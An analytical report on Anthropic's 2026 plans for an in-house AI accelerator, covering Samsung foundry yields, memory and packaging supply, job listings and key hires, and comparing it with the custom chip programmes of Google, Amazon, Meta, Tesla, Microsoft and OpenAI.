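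The low price partly makes up for poor yields. Samsung does not publish its yields, and outside estimates for late 2025 range from about 20%, in a SamMobile article (2026), to 55–60%, in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025). Most estimates for 2026, including the one in TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026), fall between 50% and 60%, but the investment firm KeyBank put the figure below 40%, according to Wccftech. Counterpoint still considered better yields the key to winning orders in the third quarter.

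If Samsung charges $20,000 per wafer and TSMC charges $30,000, a working accelerator chip from Samsung is cheaper only when Samsung's yield is more than two-thirds of TSMC's. With invented yields of 55% for Samsung and 80% for TSMC, Samsung's chip would be slightly cheaper.

But Samsung's first 2-nanometre product was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and a respectable yield on a phone chip is weak evidence about the yield on an accelerator, because most accelerators are much larger. If flaws fall at random across a wafer, a chip with four times the area has the small chip's yield raised to the fourth power. Samsung's 55% would fall to about 9% and TSMC's 80% to about 41%, and a working chip from Samsung would cost three times as much as one from TSMC. Real results are better because designers add spare circuits, switch off faulty ones and build large accelerators from several smaller pieces.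 A customer can also negotiate to pay only for working chips, which leaves the foundry with the loss.

Samsung is due to make another AI chip, Tesla's AI6, at Taylor under a $16.5 billion contract. Production has reportedly slipped by about six months because an engineering run on the 2-nanometre line was delayed.

Samsung's memory business is a stronger attraction. Samsung says it shipped the first commercial HBM4, and it makes the logic chip at the bottom of each memory stack in its own foundry. It can therefore offer a customer the processor, memory and packaging together. The Japanese AI company Preferred Networks has already placed a combined order with Samsung for 2-nanometre accelerators and packaging. Samsung may also use scarce memory to win foundry work. According to a headline listed by Design & Reuse in October, Samsung asked AMD for foundry orders in return for HBM.

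Samsung's memory business also gives it time to improve its foundry. The foundry has lost money for years, but the company as a whole made a record operating profit of 89.5 trillion won ($62 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

SiliconANGLE suggested another reason for choosing Samsung, a new method called zHBM. It places the memory stacks directly on top of the processor instead of beside it, which saves energy because data travel a shorter distance. This would particularly suit inference, which constantly reads from memory. However, the processor's heat would have to escape through or around the memory, which works less reliably when hot.

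HardverFokusz.hu named I-Cube 2.5D, a Samsung packaging method that places memory and processor side by side, for Anthropic's first chip. Nobody has reported that Anthropic plans to use zHBM, and the first chip would not use it if HardverFokusz.hu is right.

Broadcom could also bring Anthropic and Samsung together. On 25 July Samsung and Broadcom announced a five-year partnership in memory, foundry work and packaging, which they expect to be worth more than $200 billion by 2030. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, according to The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom*, though Fortune (2026) called it a contract. Such memorandums usually don't commit either side to particular purchases. Broadcom already supplies Anthropic with TPUs. If it also became the design partner for Anthropic's chip, it could take the work to Samsung's foundry, where it has its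 own capacity plans. Neither Samsung nor Broadcom has connected the partnership with Anthropic.

### Would Anthropic's own chip ease the shortage?

In April, Reuters' sources had described an Anthropic chip as a response to the shortage of accelerators. In July, Forkast presented the Samsung talks as an attempt to escape reliance on Google's TPUs and a single cloud provider. Anthropic also runs Claude on Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, so it does not depend on one provider. But its own chip would need advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and electricity, as all of these accelerators do.

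**Wafers.** Demand for the most advanced manufacturing still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, and TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full. Zeng (2026) wrote in March that TSMC had planned to raise their capacity to 165,000 wafers a month, and named Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the customers driving demand for advanced manufacturing. If Anthropic had its chip made at TSMC, it would compete with its own suppliers for manufacturing capacity. It might secure some for itself, but this would not increase the world's supply of accelerators.

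Samsung would supply wafers that Anthropic does not use today. About 60 of the largest possible chips fit on one wafer, so a first batch of 200,000 working chips would take roughly 6,700 wafers at a yield of 50%, or 33,000 at 10%. Samsung plans to make about 50,000 wafers a month at its Taylor factory, so the batch would need only four days to three weeks of planned output there. These estimates assume one large chip per accelerator, and Samsung might use its Korean factories instead.

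Other companies want this capacity too. Samsung's foundry was running at about 80% of capacity in early 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Its order backlog could approach 50 trillion won (about $33 billion), according to industry sources cited in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals* (Wang, 2026). Google has talked to Samsung about making part of a future TPU, and to Intel about making more than three million TPUs in 2028, according to Reuters' *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip*.

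Anthropic's own chip would help least with memory supply, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory for nearly all advanced accelerators outside China, whoever designs the processor. In the summer of 2026, analysts estimated that SK hynix had about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders and Samsung around a quarter. Both companies reported record profits for the second quarter, but their shares fell that week, partly because investors worried about heavy spending on new factories. This suggests that some investors expected the memory shortage to end.

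If Anthropic put 288 GB of memory on each of 200,000 chips, the same amount per chip as the TPU 8i, it would need 57.6 million GB. Choosing HBM3E would at least keep it out of the competition for HBM4. Anthropic would also be buying memory directly, and its partnerships with all three manufacturers may give it higher priority, but that would leave less memory for other companies' accelerators.

CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, mounts processors and memory stacks on a layer of fine wiring. For several years it has been as hard to get as the chips themselves. In March TSMC was aiming for 125,000 wafers of CoWoS a month, according to Zeng, and some orders were already spilling over to other firms. Counterpoint found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter, even as TSMC expanded. Samsung has separate packaging lines, so an Anthropic chip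 made and packaged there would avoid this bottleneck, but Samsung would have to package very large chips reliably.

At 1,300 watts each, 200,000 chips would draw 0.26 gigawatts of power before cooling and networking, about 2% of the more than 12 gigawatts in Anthropic's main supply agreements. The chips would need this power whether Samsung or TSMC made them. They could reduce Anthropic's power needs only by doing more work per watt than the accelerators they replaced, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

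Power could even become harder to arrange. When Anthropic uses Trainium or TPUs in the cloud, Amazon or Google provides a building with electricity, cooling and a network designed for those chips. For its own chip, Anthropic would have to find a suitable building or persuade a cloud provider to make room. Design & Reuse suggested that 200,000 chips might be a trial, because Anthropic would need its own racks, networking, power supply and cooling, and because custom-chip projects usually involve millions of chips.

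### The case for and against

The best argument for the chip is that Anthropic would control the extra supply. Samsung has foundry and packaging capacity outside TSMC, but a customer needs a design made for Samsung's process to use it. If Google moves part of its TPU production to Samsung, Google will decide how to split those chips among Anthropic, its other cloud customers and its own Gemini models. Anthropic could keep every chip it designed itself. Even a modest first batch would give Anthropic leverage in its next negotiations with suppliers.

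The main argument against making a chip with Samsung is that Anthropic may not need its own chip to benefit from Samsung's factories. Google and Broadcom can bring TPU production there, and they have a mature chip, a working compiler and customers who will buy very large quantities. Anthropic would spend money and tie up scarce engineers on a first attempt, at a foundry with uncertain yields, and it would still need the same memory and electricity. If Google used Samsung's lines for TPUs instead, the world might get more working accelerators from the same wafers.

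Which argument is stronger depends mainly on how many chips Anthropic orders and whether Samsung makes them. A batch of 200,000 is too small to change Anthropic's overall supply much, and at TSMC even a large order would mostly move Anthropic from one queue to another. At Samsung, an order of millions of chips a year would meaningfully increase the wafers and packaging available to Anthropic, provided it could also get the memory and power.

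Timing weakens the case for a first-generation Anthropic chip. If Anthropic took 15 months from July 2026, as Google did with its first TPU, it would have chips in October 2027, when much of the capacity it has already ordered should be arriving. Counterpoint expects foundries to stay busy through 2027, but an Anthropic chip would mostly be used after that.

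## August 2026: Anthropic confirms the team and advertises its jobs

On 5 August 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the company's chip plans to Business Insider. Until then, the public knew of the plans only through unnamed sources. According to The Next Web, this was the first time the company had publicly acknowledged the project.

### What Anthropic said and left out

The spokesperson said Anthropic was building an in-house silicon team and hiring engineers with experience in hardware and software. These engineers would help design chips and models together so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need". The spokesperson called this "the latest step in our multi-chip approach" and said Anthropic would keep using a "diversified hardware stack", according to Fstoppers' *Anthropic Builds a Chip Team as AI Demand Surges*. ICT Business reported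 that chips from AWS, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central to how the company scales.

The official reason for the chip was therefore performance. In April, Reuters' sources had cited a shortage of accelerators, and Jayaprakash, who covered the August statement for Reuters, again described the team as a response to it. The spokesperson didn't mention a shortage in the published remarks. The two reasons overlap, because a chip that serves more users with the same silicon and electricity also stretches a limited supply. But a small first batch would add little to Anthropic's total capacity, so performance is the more convincing reason for a first chip.

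"More efficiently" could mean less electricity per answer, less money per answer or more users per chip. Fstoppers took it to mean lower cost. Anthropic is a little more specific in its listing for a manager of the chip programme, where it calls hardware one of its most direct levers on capability, cost and reliability. The link to reliability is the least obvious, but in 2025 a fault in the TPU's compiler made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic needed the compiler's developers to help fix it.

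Anthropic's own chip would join those from more suppliers than the four the spokesperson named. The company also agreed to buy about $250 million worth of chips from Fractile, a British start-up, and may expand the order, according to Outlook Business.

Anthropic published no specifications, so the chip's speed, memory and manufacturing process were unknown. The company did not say whether the chip was for training, inference or both, and it did not name a manufacturer or give a date.

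SiliconANGLE thought the chip would probably be for inference, which is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, presents both that purpose and the wish to avoid Nvidia as fact. Anthropic had confirmed neither, and had just said that Nvidia's hardware would remain central.

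The job listings are weak evidence that SiliconANGLE was right. Anthropic wants its chip engineers to co-design chips with its inference, performance, kernels and infrastructure teams, and it doesn't name a team that trains models. But training also uses kernels and infrastructure, so the chip could still be meant for both training and inference.

### Eight kinds of engineer

The listings are better evidence of what Anthropic is building than the short statement, because they tell applicants what they would have to do. The main one, for a "Silicon Engineer", offers a salary of $320,000 to $485,000 in San Francisco, New York or Seattle. It covers eight fields at once. Together with the programme manager's listing, it also gives a fair idea of which work Anthropic would do itself:

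| Field | What the work involves | Who would probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end design | Writing the specification and the RTL | Anthropic, which would send regular releases to a design partner |
| Pre-silicon verification | Checking the design before tapeout | Anthropic, at least for new blocks of circuitry |
| Physical design | Placing the circuits and routing the wires | Anthropic for quick trials, a partner for most of the final layout |
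| Design for test | Adding circuits that help test machines find faulty chips | Anthropic for the strategy, a partner for the testing |
| Analog and mixed-signal | Circuits that handle continuously varying voltages, such as those that send data off the chip | Outside suppliers for at least some blocks, which Anthropic would choose and check |
| Technology and foundry | Choosing a manufacturing process and working with the factory | Anthropic for the choice, a foundry for the manufacture |
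| CAD and design infrastructure | Running the software that the other engineers design with | Anthropic, at least for front-end design |
| Packaging, signal integrity and power integrity | Joining the processor to its memory, keeping signals clean and the voltage steady | Anthropic for the requirements, an outside firm for the packaging |

Applicants need deep experience in only one of these fields but must know the neighbouring ones well enough to judge trade-offs that affect the whole chip. They must also have contributed personally to a chip that taped out and shipped. Anthropic warns them that they will be among "a small number of people covering a large surface" and will make important decisions without a large organisation behind them.

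Experience with AI accelerators is preferred but not required, so an engineer who has spent ten years on phone or networking chips could qualify. This gives Anthropic many more people to choose from, and it makes sense for fields such as testing and packaging, where much of the work is similar from one large chip to another. But some of the team may have to learn what a language model needs from a chip.

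The eight fields don't include architecture, although it comes first in any chip project and matters most for co-design. Anthropic expects every engineer to contribute to it from the perspective of their own field. It may already have had architects by August, or it may have expected the engineers who optimise Claude for Trainium and TPUs to do much of the work. Those engineers know better than most newcomers where existing accelerators lose time when running Claude.

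### What stays in-house

Anthropic gives applicants eight sample projects. The first is to write the specification for a compute datapath, the route numbers take through the chip's arithmetic circuits, and to defend the choice of number formats against the alternatives. Anthropic's experience with Claude is most useful for decisions like this. When its engineers switched some multiplications on Trainium2 to 8-bit numbers, they had to use the formats Amazon had chosen. On their own chip, they could decide which formats to support and how much circuitry to spend on each.

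In another project, the engineer sets up the tools for front-end design from scratch, then hands releases of the design to an "ASIC partner" on a fixed schedule. A release is a version of the RTL that both companies agree to work from. The partner can start on the layout before the logic is finished and report any blocks that are too slow or too large, which Anthropic's engineers correct in the next release. Without a fixed schedule, the partner could spend weeks laying out a block that Anthropic had already changed.

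Anthropic would also do quick trial layouts of the most critical blocks itself. The results would probably be rougher than the partner's, but the architects could get them sooner, while the plan was still easy to change.

Anthropic would rely more on suppliers for standard parts. One project is to select a PHY, a circuit that sends and receives signals between the chip and another component, and test it on the first samples. Buying a PHY saves a small team from designing some of the hardest analog circuits on the chip, but Anthropic still has to check that it works because a licensed circuit can behave differently on a new chip.

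The remaining projects include planning how a partner will test the finished chips and deciding when formal verification is worth the effort. Another is finding the causes of faults in the first samples that involve more than one field, such as a calculation that goes wrong only when the voltage drops. Anthropic also wants its engineers to try Claude on tasks such as reviewing RTL, and it advertised a separate job for teaching Claude chip design.

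Anthropic would keep the decisions that require knowledge of Claude, and partners would do more of the work that requires knowledge of a factory or an industry standard. This is a sensible division for a first chip, but it demands a lot from the small in-house team. The team had 15 people in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). If they were spread evenly over the eight fields, each field would have about two engineers, who would have to do their own design work and find the mistakes in the partners' work. Large chip companies can assign a whole department to each field.

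The salaries also suggest that much of the work would happen elsewhere. Even if all 15 people earned the maximum of $485,000, their combined pay would be about $7.3 million a year, excluding shares and benefits. That is about 1.5% of the $500 million that industry sources told Reuters it costs to design an advanced AI chip.

### The programme manager

Anthropic offers $365,000 to $435,000 for a technical program manager for silicon, who will coordinate all this work. Applicants need at least eight years' experience running chip projects and must have taken a chip to production. They should be able to explain where that project fell behind and what they did about it.

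Anthropic tells them there is "no process to inherit". An established chip company has standard milestones, design reviews and ways of tracking risks, which its engineers have refined over many projects. Anthropic's manager has to create these while the first project is running, and keep them simple enough that engineers will use them.

Much of the job is preventing one delay from causing others. At "architecture closure" the engineers stop changing the basic plan, and at "RTL freeze" they stop changing the logic except to fix errors. If a supplier delivers a PHY late, the partner can't finish the layout around it. A late RTL freeze can leave less time for layout or push the tapeout back to a date the foundry may have already given to another customer. The manager also writes each contract's statement of work, which sets out what the partner must deliver, and steps in when a partner falls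 behind.

The manager's duties include comparing vendors and choosing "technology and IP". In the chip industry, "technology" usually means the manufacturing process, such as Samsung's or TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The engineers' listing, already online on 5 August, also includes this choice. This suggests that Anthropic had not made a final choice of process by then, which is evidence against the July report that Samsung had already won the order. That report could still be right, since a company can write a general job description while its executives negotiate with a preferred manufacturer.

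The manager's listing shows that Anthropic plans to use an outside foundry rather than manufacture the chips itself, which was unclear from the August statement.

### Boards, racks and laboratories

A finished accelerator still needs a circuit board, a rack, a network, power and cooling. Google avoided much of this work with its first TPU by putting the chip on a card that fitted into existing servers. Anthropic has a more ambitious plan and is building custom hardware "from the package boundary out", according to its job advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Hardware Systems*. The chip team's main responsibility therefore ends at the package, where the hardware team takes over.

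The hardware team is also new, and its programme manager would earn the same salary as the silicon programme manager. The job involves working with original design manufacturers, which design and build equipment for other companies, and contract manufacturers, which build a customer's own design. New hardware normally goes through three rounds of trial production. Engineers first check that the basic design works, then that it meets all its requirements, including reliability, and finally that the factory can make it in large numbers. Anthropic would then try the equipment in pilot racks before adding it to the machines that serve Claude.

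This work has to start before the chip is finished. The board's designers need to know how much power the chip will draw and how much heat it will give off, and they need early samples for testing. The data centre's engineers need the same figures to plan cooling and electricity. Some components also take a long time to arrive, so Anthropic may have to order them before it knows whether the first version of the chip works.

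Anthropic would prefer a manager who has worked with liquid cooling, densely packed racks and optical connections, and who has brought a first-generation custom chip into large-scale use. A company would look for this experience if it expected to run many of its own chips together. Design & Reuse thought the need for such cooling, racks and connections might limit a first order to a trial, and the listing shows that Anthropic is hiring people to deal with that problem.

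The new hardware may also be for chips other than Anthropic's own. According to Anthropic's job listing *Hardware Systems Architect*, the hardware team is responsible for the system design of "some of the largest and most diverse accelerator fleets in the world". Broadcom is due to supply Anthropic with TPUs from 2027, and a team that can design boards and racks might be useful for those too. Anthropic could therefore benefit from the team even if it cancelled its own chip.

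Anthropic has also advertised for a manager to run its hardware laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area. The manager would join Foragers, a new team that installs equipment in racks and prepares sites for use. On its own, this job is weak evidence about the chip. Anthropic would need a laboratory where engineers could measure voltages and replace parts when testing the first samples of its own chip. But it could use the same laboratories to test equipment from its suppliers, and Foragers belongs to the part of the company that looks after data centres.

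Anthropic already has some experience of the last stage. In *Engineering Manager, Accelerator Platform*, it advertised for a manager to build up a team that takes new generations of Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from the first available chips to reliable service for users. The team also develops a software layer that hides the differences between platforms from the rest of Anthropic's inference system. An Anthropic chip would go through similar steps, but Anthropic and its partners would have to find and fix most of the faults themselves, as Amazon, Google and Nvidia do before customers get their chips.

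### Clive Chan and Amir Salek

Two of the people Anthropic hired had joined other companies' accelerator projects early. The first was Clive Chan, who announced on 6 June, two months before Anthropic confirmed the team, that he had left OpenAI. He says he was the second hardware employee in OpenAI's custom chip programme, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*. That programme produced Jalapeño.

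Chan wrote of the team he was leaving, "I don't think there's a better chip design team anywhere." He said he joined Anthropic because its team's talent, values and ambition impressed him. Pulse 2.0 reported that he had already started work when he made the announcement.

Some articles exaggerated his position. TelecomLive's *OpenAI’s Custom Chips lead Clive Chan leaves, joins Anthropic* calls him the programme's lead, but also gives his job title at both companies as "Member of Technical Staff", which AI companies use for engineers at many levels. His experience is still valuable because he spent about two and a half years at an AI company that was building a chip team from almost nothing while relying on an outside design partner, as Anthropic is now trying to do.

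On 21 August Anthropic said that Amir Salek was joining its compute team, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Salek had founded and expanded a group at Nvidia that designed systems-on-a-chip, which combine a processor and other components on one piece of silicon. He moved to Google in 2013 and built its custom chip team from nothing over the next nine years, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU之父，被Anthropic连夜挖走了* (2026). He left in 2022 and was a senior managing director at the investment firm Cerberus Capital Management before joining Anthropic, Benzinga's *Google’s Chip Veteran Just Joined Anthropic* (2026) reports.

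Bloomberg credits Salek with delivering the first seven generations of the TPU, but Google announced the chip it calls its seventh generation in 2025, three years after he left. He may have overseen its early planning, or the seven may include different versions of one generation. 新智元 calls him the "father of the TPU", which goes too far, because many people designed the chip. The 2017 paper on the first TPU has more than 70 authors, including Salek.

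Even so, few people have more relevant experience than Salek. Salek knows how a company that has never made chips can build a team, get a first accelerator into its data centres and then keep improving it. Later generations matter as much as the first, because Claude will keep changing and a single chip would soon be out of date.

Anthropic did not say that Salek would lead the chip team. He reports to James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, who helped create the programming framework JAX at Google. Bradbury, whose background is in software for accelerators, therefore oversees both the chips Anthropic buys and the person best qualified to help it design one. This should suit co-design, and it may also help Anthropic compare its own chip fairly with its suppliers' chips.

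### How far along the project was, and when a chip could arrive

The listings suggest that in August the project was still at the architecture stage. Anthropic's engineers were going to write specifications while the architecture was still taking shape, set up their design tools from scratch and choose a manufacturing process. Some work had begun, since Chan had been there since June and The Information had reported early design work and talks with Samsung. But without its front-end design tools set up, the team is unlikely to have written much of the final RTL.

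The first TPU and Jalapeño give a rough range for the time from such a start to production. The first TPU took 15 months, and at that speed Anthropic would have chips in use in November 2027. This is close to the shortest realistic time, because Anthropic plans new boards and racks and would probably need high-bandwidth memory, which the first TPU did not use.

OpenAI's programme is a closer match. Chan joined it in January 2024, when it had at most a few hardware employees, and The Information reports that OpenAI brought in Broadcom that year. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in late 2026, almost three years after Chan joined. If Anthropic took equally long from August 2026, its chip would enter service in mid-2029.

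Jalapeño's nine months of design were only part of that time. Anthropic can probably shorten the early stages, because it has hired people who have done this before and has years of detailed measurements of how Claude runs on other chips. AI tools might shorten the design work further, but they can do much less to reduce the time a foundry needs to make the wafers, or the months a respin would add if the first version had a serious fault.

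A date in 2028 therefore seems more likely than either end of the range. Fstoppers was similarly cautious, calling the chip's success a question for "2027 and beyond". Both comparisons are also with projects that produced a working chip. In July, The Information's sources said Anthropic could still abandon its project, and the August statement did not commit the company to finishing it.

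## How other AI developers' own chips have turned out, 2015 to 2026

Google and Amazon now run AI models on their own chips at a very large scale. Meta and Microsoft have needed years and more than one attempt, and Tesla closed its main project. OpenAI is the closest comparison for Anthropic because it also started with a few hired engineers and no chip business.

### Google: the TPU, in use since 2015

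Google had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but only a few programs would have benefited, and it could run those almost free on spare capacity. Jouppi and colleagues recount that in 2013 Google's engineers estimated the company would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google then started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU.

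Google's designers knew that six programs made up 95% of the work the chip had to run. Most were of types that other chip designers had neglected while focusing on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition but made up only 5% of Google's workload. Google also made the chip flexible enough to run models that its developers had not written yet. The developers used TensorFlow, Google's programming framework, which could send the same program to a GPU or a TPU, so they could move to the new chip without starting again.

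Google's first TPU took 15 months from design to deployment and easily beat the processors Google had been using. The second, in 2017, could train models as well as run them, and cloud customers could rent TPUs from 2018. By 2026 Google was on its eighth generation. TSMC manufactures the chips, and Broadcom was "heavily involved" in developing them, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google doesn't publish the size of its team.

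### Amazon: Inferentia from 2019, Trainium from 2022

Amazon got its chip team by buying Annapurna Labs, which designed networking chips and general-purpose processors for AWS before its first AI accelerator, Inferentia, reached cloud customers in December 2019. A year later Amazon said it had moved most of the GPU inference for its voice assistant, Alexa, to Inferentia. For Alexa's speech generation, it reported 25% lower latency and 30% lower cost.

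Trainium, which Amazon designed for training, became available in 2022. It drew little interest from the companies building large language models, which the research firm SemiAnalysis later blamed on weak hardware and poor software. Trainium2 followed in December 2024 and was far more successful, largely because of Anthropic, which was using more than a million of them by April 2026. Amazon took about five years and four designs, counting a second Inferentia, to get from its first accelerator to one that served most of a leading model's traffic.

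Annapurna does much of the design itself, reportedly with help from Marvell and Alchip on the physical design, and TSMC manufactures the chips. OpenAI would have to hire hundreds of engineers to build a programme as comprehensive as Amazon's or Google's, according to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*.

### Meta: an abandoned chip, then MTIA

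Meta tried out its first in-house inference chip on a small scale, was disappointed with the results and cancelled the wider rollout in 2022, according to Reuters. It then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's GPUs.

Meta continued with a less ambitious goal. The chip it revealed in April 2024, now called MTIA 200 (for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), ran only the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Its successor, MTIA 300, is for the same kind of models but can also train them. These models are much smaller than one like Claude, but Meta runs them constantly and they change less from year to year.

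In March 2026 Meta announced MTIA 300 and three further chips for a wider range of work, including generative AI. Meta had deployed only MTIA 300 by then, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so Techzine's statement that Meta had produced all four generations in less than two years is too generous.

The next chip, MTIA 400, is code-named Iris. It completed laboratory testing in March, The Spokesman-Review reported. The tests took only six weeks and found no major problems, according to an internal memo that Reuters described in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (The Standard). Reuters called this a good sign for an effort that had "floundered" since its launch more than five years earlier. Meta planned to start manufacturing the chip in September, with Broadcom as design partner and TSMC as foundry, according to *Meta to begin production of in-house AI chip in September* (Hussain,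 2026).

Even though the test went so smoothly, Meta allowed about half a year between the end of laboratory work and the start of manufacture. By early December, it does not appear to have confirmed that production had begun.

### Tesla: Dojo, 2021 to 2025

Tesla designed the Dojo computer to train its driving software on video from customers' cars. In August 2021 it presented Dojo's chip, the D1, which TSMC manufactured. Tesla said in July 2023 that it had started producing Dojo, but it kept buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

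In August 2025 Elon Musk disbanded Tesla's Dojo team. Bloomberg reported that about 20 of its members had recently left for a start-up, DensityAI. Musk said it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between two very different chip designs, because the chips it was developing for its cars and robots could also do some training. Tesla continued to design those chips, and in January 2026 Musk said it would also resume work on a third generation of Dojo.

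### Microsoft: Maia, announced in 2023

Microsoft reportedly began work on an accelerator in 2019 and announced it as Maia 100 in November 2023. It said the chip, which TSMC made, was for its Copilot assistants and OpenAI's models. But The Information reported in 2025 that Maia 100 was not running any of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft's engineers had apparently planned it for image processing, before large language models became popular.

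The Information reported that mass production of the successor had slipped from 2025 to 2026 because of staff departures and unexpected design changes, some of them to add features that OpenAI had requested. Microsoft introduced the chip, Maia 200, in January 2026. It said the chip was already running in a data centre in Iowa and offered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft had been using.

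Meta and Microsoft both have their own chips in service, but neither has shown anything close to the use that Google and Amazon make of theirs. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article (Shan, Xie and Nanos, August 2026), was too harsh in describing the Meta and Microsoft programmes as still not having got off the ground.

### OpenAI: Jalapeño, due at the end of 2026

OpenAI considered building its own chip factories but dropped the idea because it would have cost too much and taken too long, according to Fortune (2024). It decided to design chips and have other companies make them. By October 2024 it had about 20 chip engineers, including Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, who had both worked on Google's first TPU. By then it had been planning a chip for about a year and working with Broadcom for months, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC*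 (2024).

OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip on 24 June 2026. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Celestica helped with the circuit boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

**What the nine months cover**

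OpenAI (2026) says in the summary at the top of its announcement that it took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months. In the main text, it gives the period as "initial design to manufacturing tape-out", a definition it repeated in August. The nine months therefore include the logic, verification and physical layout, but not the earlier planning or the later manufacture and testing.

The whole project took much longer:

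| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Around October 2023 | OpenAI starts planning a chip |
| Middle of 2024 | Design work begins, according to SemiAnalysis |
| October 2024 | The team has about 20 people |
| February 2025 | The team has 40 people |
| November 2025 | Tapeout |
| Around May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first samples |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
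| 2027 | Planned increase in production |

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tapeout. This is probably too short, because Ho had joined by early 2024. A chip of this kind usually takes two to three years from concept to tapeout, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. If OpenAI's planning counts as the concept stage, Jalapeño took just over two years, near the short end of that range.

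The nine-month figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier reports. With tapeout in November 2025, design would have begun in February 2025. But that month Reuters' sources said OpenAI was a few months from finishing its first design, for a chip that could both train and run models, whereas Jalapeño only runs them. OpenAI may have set aside much of the earlier design and started again, or it may date "initial design" from a late point in continuous work; it has not said which. Either way, when the nine months began, the team already had 40 people and at least half a year's experience working with Broadcom.

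OpenAI says AI tools shortened some of the work. Experience also shortened it, and few companies designing their first chip can hire people who have already built one for the same purpose.

**What the tests found**

In August OpenAI published measurements of Jalapeño running three large open-weight models. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It compared Jalapeño with the best results from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 for the first model and the GB300 for the other two.

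OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports the results per kilowatt of rated chip power. Jalapeño's rating is 700 watts, against 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying each result by the chip's rating gives the work that one chip does, which appears in the last column:

| Model | Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia's | Shortest time to complete a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Jalapeño's peak throughput per chip, relative to Nvidia's |
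|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 0.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 0.8 times |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip does less work at full load than a GB300 but uses half the power. The comparison is slightly unfair to Jalapeño, which has one large processor, while each Nvidia package has two. This trade-off is what OpenAI wanted. Shan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's data centres are limited more by electricity than by money or floor space, so the company cares most about tokens per megawatt.

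Jalapeño has a larger lead when the user wants a fast answer. On DeepSeek R1, it can produce about 700 tokens a second for one user, compared with 169 on the GB300. OpenAI also says Jalapeño does 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 at 169 tokens a second. But that speed is the GB300's limit, where it can serve hardly any other users at the same time, and few operators would run it that way.

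Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers to a set of maths problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and the researchers did not run their full set of tests. They would have preferred to use their newer benchmark, which imitates AI agents working through many steps with long histories. A system that does well on single questions can still perform poorly on this work, because it has to store and find much more earlier material.

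They also thought the comparison with Blackwell was too favorable to Jalapeño. Jalapeño uses HBM4, as does Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which was already reaching customers in August. Compared with Rubin's published results from July, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, but the two were almost equal in tokens per dollar. Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, while Jalapeño's did not. OpenAI could therefore improve its figures, though Nvidia's software for Rubin was also at an early stage.

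Even with these reservations, Jalapeño is unusually good for a first chip. Shan and colleagues note that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, but they found that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several models.

**Whether deployment has begun**

OpenAI's latest stated plan, from August, was to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year. In August it was still qualifying the chip for production, and by early December it had apparently not announced that the chip was serving customers.

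OpenAI expected to deploy only a limited number of systems with its Jalapeño chip in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that year's chips arriving towards its end. In August OpenAI had only engineering samples, but TSMC was already making a revised version that should do about 25% more work per watt. OpenAI planned to collect reliability data with its data-centre partners until January.

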